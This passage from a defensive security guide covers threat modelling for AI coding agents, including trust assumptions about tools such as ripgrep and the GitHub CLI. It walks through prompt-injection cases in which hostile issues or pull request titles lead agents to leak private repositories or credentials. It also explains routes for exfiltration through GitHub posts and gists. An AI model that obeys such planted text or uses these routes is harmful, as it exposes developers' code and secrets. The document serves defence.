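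- **Reading:** the item's integrity tags must include all the tags in the agent's required minimum, and the agent must already hold all of the item's secrecy tags.
- **Writing:** the destination must hold all of the agent's secrecy tags, and the agent must hold all of the destination's integrity tags.

Under the writing rule, an agent that carries a private repository's secrecy tag could not post to a public issue, because the issue lacks that tag. GitHub's system tracks secrecy but does not yet enforce this part of the rule, so it cannot prevent a leak from one repository to another.

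The main strength of this approach is that it does not depend on recognising hostile wording. An attacker can rephrase a planted instruction until a content filter misses it, but rephrasing does not improve the attacker's standing in the project. The lower levels of standing may be easy to reach, however, since one harmless accepted contribution would probably be enough to qualify as a contributor.

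The approach fails if someone takes over a maintainer's account, because the filter will label the intruder's comments as approved. GitHub Next acknowledges this and relies on a firewall, a sandbox and limits on the agent's output to contain the damage.

A less obvious gap is that a trusted account can pass on text someone else wrote. The built-in list of trusted bots includes Dependabot, which proposes updates to a project's dependencies and commonly quotes their maintainers' release notes. Those quotations would presumably get the bot's approved level. Everything in a private repository also counts as approved, which would include a customer's message that an integration had copied into an issue. A fake error report copied this way could reach an agent as approved text.

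Integrity filtering is a feature of GitHub's workflows, where it covers both the GitHub MCP server and the GitHub command-line client. A developer whose agent runs on a laptop can still add the integrity levels to the inventory as an extra column and extend them to other sources. An arbitrary web page would be rated "none", and a build log would get the lowest level of anything that can print to it. The developer could then decide, for instance, that an agent with access to production credentials should read nothing below "approved".

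### How often planted text works

In 2025, Liu and colleagues measured attack success rates of 41 to 84 per cent using AIShellJack, a framework for testing coding assistants automatically. It contained 314 planted instructions covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The researchers ran each test once, across five software projects, with the approval prompts turned off. A manual check of 339 results found the automatic scoring 99.1 per cent accurate.

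Those rates are out of date, but two comparisons within the experiment are still useful. The editor made a large difference even when the model was the same. Attacks on Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded 69.1 per cent of the time in Cursor and 52.2 per cent in GitHub Copilot, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro the rates were 76.8 and 41.1 per cent. Wording mattered even more. When Liu and colleagues varied the text around the same 20 instructions, the number of successes ranged from 0 to 19. Testing only one unpersuasive wording can therefore make an agent look much safer than it is.

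*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the Anthropic announcement that Willison was discussing, reports far lower attack success rates for newer Claude models in a July 2026 evaluation. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test the versions of Claude Code and Codex that were current on 17 July. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. An attack counted as successful if it led to an irreversible action that could harm the user, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud.

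| Models and setting | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0 of 720 |
| Anthropic's latest models with permission checks bypassed | 0.09 per cent on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode | 5.83 per cent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Full Access mode | 19.03 per cent |

The percentages are consistent with 720 runs for each model, which would mean 42 successful attacks on Codex in Auto-review mode and 137 in Full Access mode. An average of 0.09 per cent across three Claude models would be 2 successes in 2,160 runs. The Claude models resisted almost every attack without auto mode, which left it almost nothing to stop, so the result gives very little evidence of how much protection auto mode adds. For Codex, the difference between the two modes was large enough to measure.

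Anthropic's sponsorship and the design of the test are both reasons for caution. Trajectory Labs gave both products the same generic browser integration, without the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own browser extensions. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on browser tasks, so its rates might have been lower with OpenAI's extension. Anthropic advises treating the results as a measurement of the underlying model. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review the week before the announcement.

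The testers tuned their attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that does not appear in the results. This put all the tested models in the same position, but none of them faced an attack designed specifically to defeat it.

### What 0 of 720 shows

Even taken at face value, a run of failures does not prove that the true success rate is zero. The usual upper bound is the highest rate that would still leave a 5 per cent chance of seeing no successes. If each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of no successes is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives *p* close to 3/*n*, so the 95 per cent upper bound for 720 independent runs is about 0.4 per cent.

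However, ten runs of one scenario are not ten separate attacks. A model that recognises a planted instruction in one run will probably recognise it in the other nine. If all ten runs of a scenario always came out the same way, there would be only 72 independent observations, and the upper bound would be about 4 per cent. The appropriate figure lies somewhere between that and the bound that treats every run as independent. The results cannot narrow this range, because no attack succeeded and so there is no way to tell whether successes cluster in particular scenarios.

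Results for an older model suggest that such clustering can be strong. VentureBeat reports that, in a graphical setting without safeguards, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time on a single attempt and 78.6 per cent of the time within 200 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, 20 would have been enough to reach 98 per cent. Attacks evidently kept failing in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others. A cautious reader should therefore plan around the 4 per cent bound.

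Even at the lower bound, a true rate of 0.4 per cent, an attacker who made 200 independent attempts would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Both bounds are also valid only if the 72 scenarios are a random sample of the attacks a developer will meet, but a real attacker searches for attacks that work. Willison asked for more independent confirmation before accepting that Anthropic had solved the problem. Later that month, Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reported that an outside researcher had got an attack past auto mode and put its success rate at 80 per cent, although the model had not followed planted instructions in the usual sense.

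### When the planted text is the task

Another test from July 2026 gave a very different result. Vaughan (2026) summarises IssueTrojanBench, in which Singh, Yang and Chen ran malicious issues against Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop 4,176 times. The issues got past every safeguard 66.5 per cent of the time. In one category of attack, the issue includes an instruction to install a disguised package that the project supposedly needs. Most of the defence came from the model's own refusals rather than the surrounding software.

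The role of the text probably explains part of the gap between 66.5 per cent and zero. When a developer asks an agent to resolve an issue, the agent is supposed to follow the issue's instructions. A web page that tells the agent to send a password somewhere conflicts with the developer's request, which gives the model a chance to detect the attack. Strangers may have written both texts, but a harmful instruction is harder to spot in the issue. The inventory should therefore also record whether the agent is supposed to follow each text or only consult it.

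TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own tests found few failures when the attack arrived directly in the chat, and more when it came through tools and outside content. Failures through tools matter more when choosing a coding agent, because almost everything in the inventory reaches the model through a tool.

### Figures for newer models

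Attack success rates also fell between two of Anthropic's models, from 2.09 per cent for Opus 4.8 to 0.41 per cent for Claude Fable 5, in coding tests that let the attacker adapt over 200 attempts per scenario (Digital Applied, 2026). OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. Those flags do not measure resistance to prompt injection, so they give no basis for adjusting the July figures for Codex.

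The July evaluation also predates Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The Fable 5.2 system card, reviewed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), has a section on prompt injection in agents, and a developer who uses that model should take the rate from there. The threat model should list the model, date, harness version and kind of text for each rate it includes.

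## Writing down the assumptions made about each tool

Untrusted text does damage only through the tools an agent calls, so the threat model also needs to include the developer's trust assumptions about those tools. *Using trust assumptions with security requirements* (Haley, Laney and colleagues, 2005) describes an analyst who wants to rely on a backup generator. The analyst could investigate the manufacturer, then everything the manufacturer depends on, and so on. The analyst ends that search by making a trust assumption, accepting that the generator will behave as expected.

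Nobody can avoid making trust assumptions. Haley, Laney and colleagues (2008) point out in *Security Requirements Engineering* that anyone making a security argument assumes, at a minimum, that whatever the argument leaves out will do no harm. Writing the assumptions down lets people reject the bad ones.

The 2005 paper shows this with software for Secure Electronic Transaction, a standard for paying by card online. The first version of the security argument needed four trust assumptions, and three of them failed on inspection. Nothing supported the assumption that only authorised people would use the customer's computer. Account details were assumed to be invisible outside that computer, but a virus could expose them. Merchants were also assumed to be unable to see the details, but the standard lets the payment gateway send them back to the merchant. The revised design added a passphrase,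 which required a new assumption that customers would keep it secret. A French bank found that too risky and required a smartcard as well.

### What "we trust this tool" can mean

A developer who trusts ripgrep, a popular program for searching files, probably means that its authors are honest and competent. That belief may be correct, but it leaves most of these eight questions unanswered:

1. Which program actually runs? The command `rg` is only a name. The shell finds the program by checking aliases and then a list of directories, so a different program called `rg` can run if it comes earlier in the search.
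2. Who can change its configuration? Git's documentation warns that some settings and hooks (scripts that Git runs at certain moments) can make it run arbitrary shell commands. Cloning a stranger's repository is generally safe because cloning copies neither. But settings can also come from unexpected places. GitHub's *Git security vulnerability announced* (2022) describes a flaw, since fixed, that let one user of a shared machine plant settings in a folder above another user's working directory.
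3. What can its arguments make it do? ripgrep normally prints matching lines, but one of its options starts another program for each file it searches.
4. Whose authority does it use? A search opens files under the developer's account. Other tools also use a stored login, or pass the work to a service that has more privileges than the developer.
5. What does it read? The answer should include where the contents go. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) considers a compiler and an agent that open the same file under the same account. What the compiler reads ends up in a program on the same machine, but what the agent reads enters the model's context and leaves the machine.
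6. Who wrote its output? ripgrep adds the file names and line numbers, but the matching lines come from whoever wrote the files.
7. What does it change? Even `git status`, which shows what a developer has edited, can rewrite the index, a file Git uses to keep track of the project's contents.
8. Which other program later acts on that change? An edit to a build script has no effect until the next build runs it. For this reason, *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* trusts the compiler only if the agent cannot alter the build instructions or the compiler's options.

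Confirming one assumption about a tool doesn't confirm the others. A genuine copy of ripgrep with clean settings can still start an attacker's program if the agent passes it the wrong option. An editing tool restricted to writing in the workspace can still write a script that the next build will run.

### The assumption register

An assumption register is a table with one row for each trust assumption in the security argument. For each assumption, Haley and colleagues recorded which part of the system it concerned, its effect, what it depended on, why the analyst believed it, and which security requirements it supported. *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2021) describes a template by Shostack that also covers the impact if the assumption is wrong and who will follow it up.

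A register for a coding agent needs six columns. The table below lists them vertically, with a definition of each and a complete example entry for ripgrep.

| Column | What to record | Entry for ripgrep |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | One claim that a test could show to be false | A search run by the agent starts no other program |
| Who could make it false | Everyone who could do so, by any route | Anyone whose text the agent reads, because the agent chooses the options; anyone who can change ripgrep's settings file or the environment variable that locates it; whoever supplied the installed copy |
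| Is untrusted text enough? | Whether an attacker could succeed just by getting the agent to read something | Yes: a planted instruction could lead the agent to add the option that starts a program |
| Consequence | What would happen, and to which asset | A script from the repository runs under the developer's account and can read the developer's credentials |
| Control | What prevents the failure or limits the damage | The harness accepts only listed search options, clears the variable that locates the settings file, and asks the developer about any other search command; a sandbox keeps any program that does start away from credentials and the network |
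| Test | How to check the claim and the controls, who last did so, and when | In a disposable container, record every program that starts during ordinary searches; then try to start a harmless program through the option and through a settings file, and confirm that neither attempt works; repeat after each update to ripgrep or the harness |

The row needs two preventive controls because a harness that checks only the command would miss options set in a settings file.

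The harness should work from a list of permitted options because a list of forbidden ones is likely to have gaps. King made this argument on Git's mailing list about settings that can run commands. Git has many of these settings, so anyone marking the unsafe ones individually could easily overlook one, or later add a new one without marking it. King also warned that restricting settings by default would affect many people. Restricting an agent's tools has the same drawback, because any option missing from the permitted list can interrupt legitimate work.

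Some assumptions can't be tested as directly as this one. Moffett, Nuseibeh and colleagues (2006), in *Arguing satisfaction of security requirements*, distinguish properties an analyst can demonstrate, such as the type of encryption in use, from those they can only argue for, such as people's willingness to protect their passwords. A developer can demonstrate that a search started no other program, but can only argue that ripgrep's maintainers will not publish a malicious update. When an assumption can only be argued for, the test column should give the reasons for believing it and the news that would make the developer reconsider.

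A single tool usually needs several rows. The assumption "A search reads only files in the workspace" belongs in a separate row because it has a different consequence and a different control. If the agent searches the developer's home directory, the contents of a private key could enter the context and go to the model's provider without any other program starting. The control is to limit the paths that a search can open.

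### Assumptions that fail without a compromised machine

The column on untrusted text records whether an attacker could break each assumption by changing only the text the agent reads. To fill it in, the developer can imagine that this is all the attacker can change, and that every program on the machine is genuine and works as documented. If the assumption could still fail, a command with a hostile purpose is enough to break it. Otherwise, the attacker would have to compromise the machine or something it depends on.

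| Assumption | Is untrusted text enough? | What would make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| The installed `rg` is the program its authors published | No | Someone replaces the program |
| The operating system enforces file permissions | No | Someone exploits a flaw in the operating system |
| A search starts no other program | Yes | The agent adds an option that starts one |
| A search reads only files in the workspace | Yes | The agent gives a path outside it |
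| A push publishes only work the developer wants to publish | Yes | The agent runs the push because of a planted instruction |

Published defences often assume that no attacker has already compromised the machine. *AgentTrust* (2026), which checks an agent's tool calls before they run, assumes that no attacker already controls the software running the agent. This is reasonable, because such an attacker could probably turn the checks off. Developers relied on similar assumptions long before they used agents, and existing precautions such as security updates and signed packages help keep those assumptions true.

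The assumptions that text alone can break used to hold because the developer typed the command. ripgrep could already start other programs, but a developer had no reason to use that option against their own machine. These assumptions are the main addition that a coding agent's threat model makes to an older one for the same tools.

An air traffic control project had a similar problem. In a 2008 paper, Haley and colleagues analysed a plan to track aircraft by the positions they broadcast, and listed 12 ways the security argument could fail. Nine involved sabotaged equipment, two involved outside interference that blocked the service, and one involved someone deliberately transmitting a false position. The project considered this last case an unacceptable terrorist risk. More reliable receivers would not have helped, because even a receiver that works perfectly passes on false positions. The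 researchers proposed an independent check that calculates where a signal came from by comparing its arrival times at several receivers.

A tool runs a hostile command the same way it runs a legitimate one. Any check on the command's purpose therefore has to use something the attacker did not write, such as the developer's original request or a limit set before the agent started reading.

One complication in the sorting is that a stranger may have written files in the project as well as text. This risk is older than agents, because a malicious change to a test script that gets past review will also harm a developer who runs the tests by hand. An agent increases the risk because it may run the script without being asked, or on a branch that nobody has reviewed.

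The second complication is that the answer can change during a session. If the agent can write to the developer's home directory, a planted instruction could lead it to edit a settings file there, and every later command that reads the file would run on a compromised machine. Text alone would then have broken an assumption that seemed to fail only after a break-in. Answering the seventh and eighth questions helps to catch this, since it involves tracing each change to the program that later uses it.

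### Two assumptions precise enough to check

*ParseGap* is a good example of stating assumptions precisely. Li built ShellPlan, a program that checks a command and then starts the approved programs without passing the command text to a shell. A proof shows that, under two assumptions labelled A1 and A2, ShellPlan can cause only certain programs to start and only certain files to change.

A1 makes Li's threat model a condition of the proof. It assumes that inherited environment variables are trustworthy, as are configuration and programs outside the workspace, and that the adversary controls only the text the agent reads and the files inside the workspace. The proof therefore does not cover attacks that begin with a replaced system program or a tampered personal settings file.

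A2 is about a fixed list of utilities, including `cat`, `sort`, ripgrep and a few Git commands that inspect a repository. It applies only when ShellPlan has checked the utility's options, any variables set in the command and, for Git, the repository's configuration. Under those conditions, A2 makes three claims:

- The utility writes no files, except for temporary files made by `sort` and updates to Git's index by `git status` and `git diff`.
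- It starts no other program unless configuration that A1 trusts tells it to.
- It interprets its options in the same way as ShellPlan.

A2 excludes every program not on the list, including some of the most common development commands, such as `make`, `npm` and the Python test runner `pytest`, all of which can run code from the project.

A2 is useful against a hostile caller because it covers only calls whose options ShellPlan has already checked. An attacker cannot make it false just by steering the agent towards a different option. The simpler assumption that `sort` only prints sorted lines fails when an agent uses the option that names an output file. A developer can often fix an assumption like this by restricting it to the calls that a control lets through.

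Li audited A2 in two ways. The first audit checked whether each of 1,213 options across 20 utility specifications takes the next word of the command as its value. A checker that gets this wrong could treat an output file as harmless. An earlier round found nine mismatches, and the final round found none. For the second audit, Li ran nine Git commands with each of the 85 Git settings that ShellPlan permits. Li traced all 765 runs and found none in which Git started an unexpected program.

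These checks support A2 but do not fully establish it. ShellPlan and a utility can agree about where an option ends even if that option writes files. The Git audit may have run each combination of setting and command only once, in which case it could miss a setting that is harmless with one value and dangerous with another. Li also tested particular versions of the utilities, including Git 2.43.0 and ripgrep 14.1.0, and a later version could add an option or change what an existing one does.

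Under its read-only policy, ShellPlan approved 348 commands from recorded sessions of real agents. Five of them changed a file, and in each case the file was Git's index, which A2 lists as an exception. Without that exception, A2 would state that the utilities write nothing, and these five ordinary commands would disprove it.

Li did not audit A1, and no general audit could settle it because it depends on the individual machine. A developer who relies on ShellPlan would need to check which programs the command names refer to, which variables the agent's commands inherit, and who or what can change the configuration outside the workspace. If another of the agent's tools can write outside the workspace, the agent may be able to change that configuration, and an attacker who steers the agent is no longer limited in the way A1 requires.

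### How written assumptions go wrong

The best evidence about how people write assumptions comes from Van Landuyt and Joosen, who collected 640 of them from 96 threat models of one system, a commercial service that produces and delivers documents such as invoices and payslips. Master's students wrote 91 of the models in a two-and-a-half-hour session, and security experts wrote the other five. All 96 models used STRIDE. The researchers classified each assumption by role and content, partly by hand and partly by searching for keywords.

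About 59 per cent of the assumptions excluded threats from the analysis. For example, "Encryption keys are stored safely" removes every threat that begins with a stolen key. Only about 30 per cent included an explanation of their effect on the threat model, and the researchers had to work out the rest from context. They could find no role for some, such as the assumption that two components communicated through sockets.

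These two findings show why the register needs a column for consequences. If an assumption that excluded a threat turns out to be false, the threat is back in scope. Without a record of which threats the assumption excluded, someone has to repeat much of the analysis to find them. Van Landuyt and Joosen therefore recommend recording both the assumption and the threats it excludes.

Only about 9 per cent of the assumptions referred to an attacker's abilities or motives, even indirectly. An assumption such as "passwords are encrypted" leaves out who might make it false. The register's second column is for naming those people.

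The researchers judged most of the assumptions plausible. The exceptions were 39 of the students' 602, such as a claim that payslips and invoices contain nothing very sensitive, and one of the experts' 38. The students' 39 came from 23 people, about a quarter of the students. The exact percentages may not apply to coding agents, because the study covered one system and mostly inexperienced modellers. However, using assumptions to exclude threats does not seem to be just a beginner's mistake, since 28 of the experts' 38 assumptions did the same.

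Assumptions about tools are often too broad to test. In *AgentBouncer*, Joos and Pradel (2026) present a defence that judges an agent's requests to the operating system, and they trust "the installed system tools". That assumption is enough to define an experiment, but a developer could not test it as a row in a register, because it doesn't specify which tools it covers or what they must not do. The same threat model allows for malicious scripts downloaded by the user or an earlier agent run, so the boundary between a trusted tool and a dangerous script matters. Joos and Pradel are more precise about the company that runs the language model. They assume that it does not misuse or expose the data it receives, and that the attacker cannot read or change requests sent to it.

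Familiarity makes broad assumptions hard to notice. In the air traffic project, Haley and colleagues found that experts sometimes didn't question an assumption because the equipment had always behaved that way. Outsiders were more likely to ask about it. The researchers found it useful to ask of any claim, "why is this claim true?" and "what happens if it is not true?" A developer who has used Git for ten years could have a colleague ask them these questions about each row.

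Another error is to leave an assumption without an owner. Assumptions become false as software changes, and a row with no name beside it may go unchecked for years. On a team, one person might choose the agent's settings while another maintains the build scripts, and each might expect the other to check how the settings and scripts interact. A developer working alone knows who is responsible but still needs a reminder, so the test column should list the events that call for a new check. Some assumptions also need a person to accept the risk. In the card-payment study, no analyst could inspect every merchant, so Haley and colleagues let the customer and other stakeholders decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

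A third error is to record a control as a fact. About 40 per cent of the assumptions in the STRIDE study described security features, most of which were supposed to remove a threat. For a coding agent, this error would be writing "the sandbox blocks changes outside the workspace" and crossing out every threat that involves such a change. That would have been wrong for the version of Codex in which a matching allow rule also turned the sandbox off. The sandbox belongs in the control column of the threats it limits, and the assumption that "the sandbox applies to every command the agent runs" needs its own row. That assumption can be tested by adding an allow rule for a harmless command that writes outside the workspace, having the agent run it, and checking whether the sandbox stops the write.

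## Checking the assumptions about the GitHub CLI

The GitHub CLI (`gh`) is GitHub's command-line client. It can list issues, open pull requests, download releases and post comments. GitHub now adapts it for agents. Since September 2026, `gh` has printed its full help text when a coding agent misuses a command, according to Releasebot's *Github CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

gh is a good tool to examine first because it supplies all three of Willison's ingredients for data theft. It reads private repositories, prints issues that strangers wrote, and publishes text where strangers can read it.

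### How gh gets and keeps its authority

gh identifies the developer to GitHub with a token, a string that works like a password. GitHub's *gh auth login*, the manual page for logging in, describes the usual route. The developer approves the login in a browser, and gh saves the token in the operating system's credential store, such as Keychain on a Mac. If gh can't find or use a credential store, it writes the token to a plain text file instead. `gh auth status` shows where the token is, and it is worth running once on each machine because this fallback is automatic.

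Even a working credential store does little to keep the token from an agent. The command `gh auth token` prints it, and other programs may be able to read it directly. *GitHub CLI's New Expiring Tokens Still Leave Your Refresh Token Exposed* (Suzuki, 2026) describes a test on a Mac in which one command returned a gh login's tokens from Keychain without a confirmation dialog. Suzuki develops a rival tool and was testing for a weakness, not reporting a theft. But according to gh's own documentation, any program running as the developer can retrieve the tokens the same way.

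gh also accepts a token from an environment variable, `GH_TOKEN` or `GITHUB_TOKEN`, and prefers it to the stored login. The manual recommends this for automation. Other programs that the agent starts normally inherit the variable too, whether or not they have anything to do with GitHub.

Before version 2.103.0, released on 21 October 2026, the browser login always produced a token with no expiry date. That version added an option that instead gives gh an access token that lasts eight hours and a refresh token that it exchanges for new access tokens. Suzuki points out that the refresh token lapses only after six months without use, and that each exchange produces a new one. Someone who steals it can therefore keep getting access tokens on another machine. Expiry limits the damage from a leaked access token, but it does not reduce what an agent can do during a session.

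Logging out of gh deletes the local copy of the login but leaves the token valid, according to GitHub's *gh-auth-logout*. The developer can revoke gh's access in GitHub's account settings, but that cancels every token gh has ever generated for the account, on all devices. If only one token has leaked, anyone who finds it can submit it for cancellation to GitHub's revocation service, which began accepting tokens from apps such as gh in March (GitHub, 2026).

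### What the minimum scopes permit

A scope is a category of permission attached to a token. gh requires at least three.

| Scope | What it permits |
|---|---|
| `repo` | Reading and changing code, issues, pull requests and many settings in every public and private repository where the developer's account may do so |
| `read:org` | Reading the membership, teams and projects of the developer's organisations |
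| `gist` | Creating and editing gists, which are pieces of text or code that GitHub hosts outside any repository |

GitHub's *gh auth refresh*, the manual page for changing a login's scopes, states that nobody can remove these three scopes. The command's `--remove-scopes` option works only on extra ones, such as permission to delete repositories. A browser login therefore can't be read-only, and it always includes a way to publish. The developer also can't restrict it to chosen repositories. Suzuki adds that organisations can't restrict gh through their own settings either, because GitHub classes it as a privileged app.

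An agent can ask for more scopes with the same command, but gh then opens a browser for the developer to approve the request. This is a useful control as long as the developer reads the page and the agent can't operate the browser. Approved scopes stay with the login until someone removes them, so an old login may have more than the minimum.

### Sorting gh commands by what they put at risk

The `gh` prefix indicates very little about what a command can do, so it helps to group the commands in a threat model by the assumption each one could violate.

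| Group | Examples | Assumption at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Return text that strangers may have written | `gh issue view`, `gh pr diff`, `gh search issues` | Reading has no effect on what the agent does next |
| Publish | `gh issue comment`, `gh pr create`, `gh gist create` | Everyone who can read the destination may see what the agent posts |
| Reveal or widen credentials | `gh auth token`, `gh auth refresh --scopes` | The agent can use the login but cannot copy or extend it |
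| Call the API directly | `gh api` | The subcommand shows whether the agent is reading or writing |
| Run an extension | Any command that an extension adds | GitHub wrote the code that uses the login |

Blocking `gh auth token` would not keep the token hidden, because other commands can print it too. Automic Vault's *gh-cli* is a modified version of gh that asks a person before it prints a stored token. It has to guard at least four commands, one of which does not appear in gh's help.

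`gh api` sends GitHub whatever request the caller specifies, so it can do what most other commands in the table do. It sends a read request by default but switches to a write when the caller adds data fields. GitHub also has a GraphQL interface, where reads and writes go to the same address by the same method and only the content of the query distinguishes them. A developer who adds an allow rule for `gh api` after watching the agent look something up has also allowed the agent to change settings, post comments and merge code.

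Extensions are separate programs that gh runs as if they were its own commands. They can get the login token by calling `gh auth token`, and GitHub warns extension writers in its release notes not to store the token, because it may now expire. The developer should treat each extension as a new tool with its own rows in the register.

Four assumptions about gh are worth testing because developers rarely state them. All four fail when an agent reads a hostile issue, even if gh works as documented.

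### "A read command is harmless"

`gh issue view` changes nothing on GitHub, but, like `cat README.md`, it puts other people's text into the agent's context. Reading can also expose private data to an attacker. In June 2026 GitHub added a preview command, `gh repo read-file`, that prints a file from a repository without cloning it. With an ordinary login, this works on every private repository the developer can open. A sandbox that confines the agent to files in the workspace does not prevent this, because the command fetches the file over the network.

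More conventional security flaws in gh have also broken the assumption. GitHub fixed ten vulnerabilities in four releases between 2 July and 30 September 2026. One let strangers' text reach the developer's terminal as control codes, and another let some download commands write to an unintended file on the developer's machine. A third let a search result change where gh installed skill files, which are instructions for agents. Updating gh removes these flaws, so the register should record the installed version. Updates will not stop an issue's text from entering the agent's context, because the command is meant to put it there.

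The assumption can be narrowed to "`gh issue view` makes no change on GitHub or to the developer's files," which a developer can test. The threat model then has to cover separately what the agent might do after reading the issue.

### "Output from GitHub is as trustworthy as GitHub"

Like Sentry, GitHub delivers text that strangers wrote. Comment and Control, a case published in April 2026, shows how little text an attacker needs.

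Guan's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) describes attacks on three agents that run on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs on build servers. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. Each agent's task included reading the titles, descriptions or comments of issues and pull requests, and each could reach the host repository's API keys and access tokens. SecurityWeek reports that a crafted pull request title was enough to make the Claude agent run commands, extract credentials and present them as a security finding or write them to the job's log. Issue comments led the Gemini agent to reveal a complete API key.

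These were demonstrations, and all three companies paid the researchers for them. But *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reports that none of the companies issued a public advisory or a CVE, the standard identifier that security tools use to recognise vulnerable software. Guan told Lyons that some users were still on a vulnerable version. A team that waits for an automated warning may never get one, so it has to check the version itself.

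A developer can trust that "GitHub correctly identifies the author of each comment". Because gh can return the author along with the text, a script could drop comments from people with no standing in the project before the agent sees them. In GitHub's own workflows, integrity filtering does this for gh automatically.

### "A task on one repository touches only that repository"

When a developer runs gh inside a project, it works on that project's repository by default. This default is a convenience and does not confine the command. An option or a web address can point the same command at another repository, and the developer's login covers them all.

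The GitHub MCP leak of May 2025 depended on this. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner (2025), of the security company Invariant Labs, set up a demonstration account with one public repository and several private ones, and connected it to Claude Desktop through GitHub's MCP server. This gave the agent access to all the repositories. They then placed a hostile issue in the public repository and asked the agent to look at the open issues there. The agent, running Claude 4 Opus, read the private repositories and opened a pull request in the public one that contained the names of private projects, the user's salary and their plan to move to South America.

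Every tool in this attack worked as intended. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner conclude that GitHub can't fix the problem with a patch to its server, because the fault is in how the agent combines permitted actions. They propose a rule limiting an agent to one repository per session. Invariant sells software that enforces such rules, but the logic doesn't depend on its product. The rule would block some legitimate tasks that span repositories, such as updating a library and the application that uses it. On a machine with an unrestricted shell, the rule would also have to cover `gh api`, `git clone` and any other program that can use the login.

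GitLost, an attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows that the security company Noma disclosed in July 2026, produced the same kind of leak on a build server. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that the attacker needed only to post one crafted issue in a public repository. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) reports that the workflow in Noma's test started when someone assigned an issue. The agent could also read a private repository in the same organisation, and it pasted that repository's contents into a public comment.

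Reports of GitLost differ on who could have prevented it. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* describes a flaw with no code fix, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes the leak to the workflow's configuration. Both can be right. No patch can guarantee that a model will ignore malicious instructions in an issue, but a GitHub Actions job's built-in token normally covers only its own repository, so someone had to give this agent wider access. Without that access, the issue could still have misled the agent, but it would have had no private code to publish.

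A claim about the token, such as "This token can open only the repository the agent is working on," is therefore safer than a claim about the task. GitHub enforces that limit whatever the agent has read, and the developer can test it by requesting a different private repository with the token, which should fail.

### "Posting to GitHub is not exfiltration"

Posting private code to GitHub can expose it even if it is already stored there, because the post may have a wider audience than the repository. A developer may overlook this because the same company stores both. In the MCP leak, the data moved from a private repository to a public pull request, and in GitLost it moved to a public comment. Guan describes GitHub as the attacker's command-and-control channel in Comment and Control, meaning that the hostile instructions arrived and the stolen credentials left through GitHub.

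This weakens a common network control, a firewall that lets an agent contact only GitHub. The firewall will stop the agent from following a planted instruction to send a password to an attacker's server, but not from posting the password in a GitHub comment, because the comment goes to an approved address. To tell a leak from an ordinary comment, the firewall would have to inspect each request, and even then the attacker can ask the agent to encode the data.

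Some of the ways gh can send data off the machine are easy to overlook. A gist belongs to no repository, so a check on the destination repository misses it. Pull request titles, branch names and commit messages can also carry data. Since September 2026, gh can upload local images and videos to issues and pull requests, which could expose screenshots of customer records or unreleased products. Deleting a public post may come too late, because GitHub emails comments to people who follow the issue.

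Checking whether the destination is public catches the worst cases, but a private repository can also have readers who shouldn't see the data. An agent might read one client's code and then comment in a repository shared with another client. The better assumption to check is that everyone who can read the destination is allowed to see everything the agent has read in this session. This soon becomes hard to verify in a long session, which is a good reason to start a new session for each repository. GitHub's workflows also stage an agent's writes so that other checks can run before publication.

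### What carries over from build servers to a laptop

Comment and Control and GitLost both ran on GitHub Actions, but the MCP leak involved a desktop application. *GitInject* (2026), a study of attacks on automated code review, examines build server workflows in which an outside contribution triggers the agent before any maintainer has approved the contribution. On a laptop, a hostile issue has no effect until the developer asks the agent to read it, and the developer may see the command that posts the result.

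That second protection is weaker than it sounds. At the time of the MCP leak, Claude Desktop asked users to confirm each tool call by default, but Milanta and Beurer-Kellner note that many users permanently allow a tool and stop watching.

A build server's built-in token usually expires when the job ends, while an ordinary gh login stays valid until someone revokes it. The attack in GitLost succeeded only because somebody had granted extra access. On a laptop, the same attack would not need that, since the login already covers every private repository the developer can open.

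The July 2026 tests showed that newer models are much harder to mislead than the Claude 4 Opus of 2025, but if a hostile issue does mislead one, the token still permits the same actions.

### Giving the agent a narrower credential

Since the browser login's permissions can't be narrowed, the remedy is to give the agent a different credential. The four main options can be combined.

| Remedy | What a misled agent can still do | Main cost |
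|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained token | Anything its permissions allow in the chosen repositories, under the developer's name | Creating and renewing a token for each project or client |
| GitHub App token under a bot identity | Anything the app's permissions allow in the chosen repositories, under the bot's name | Registering the app, protecting its key and replacing the token every hour |
| Read-only token | Read private code in the chosen repositories and send it out by a route other than GitHub | The developer has to post comments and open pull requests |
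| Proxy that holds the credential | Make any request that the proxy's rules allow | Writing the rules and blocking every route around the proxy |

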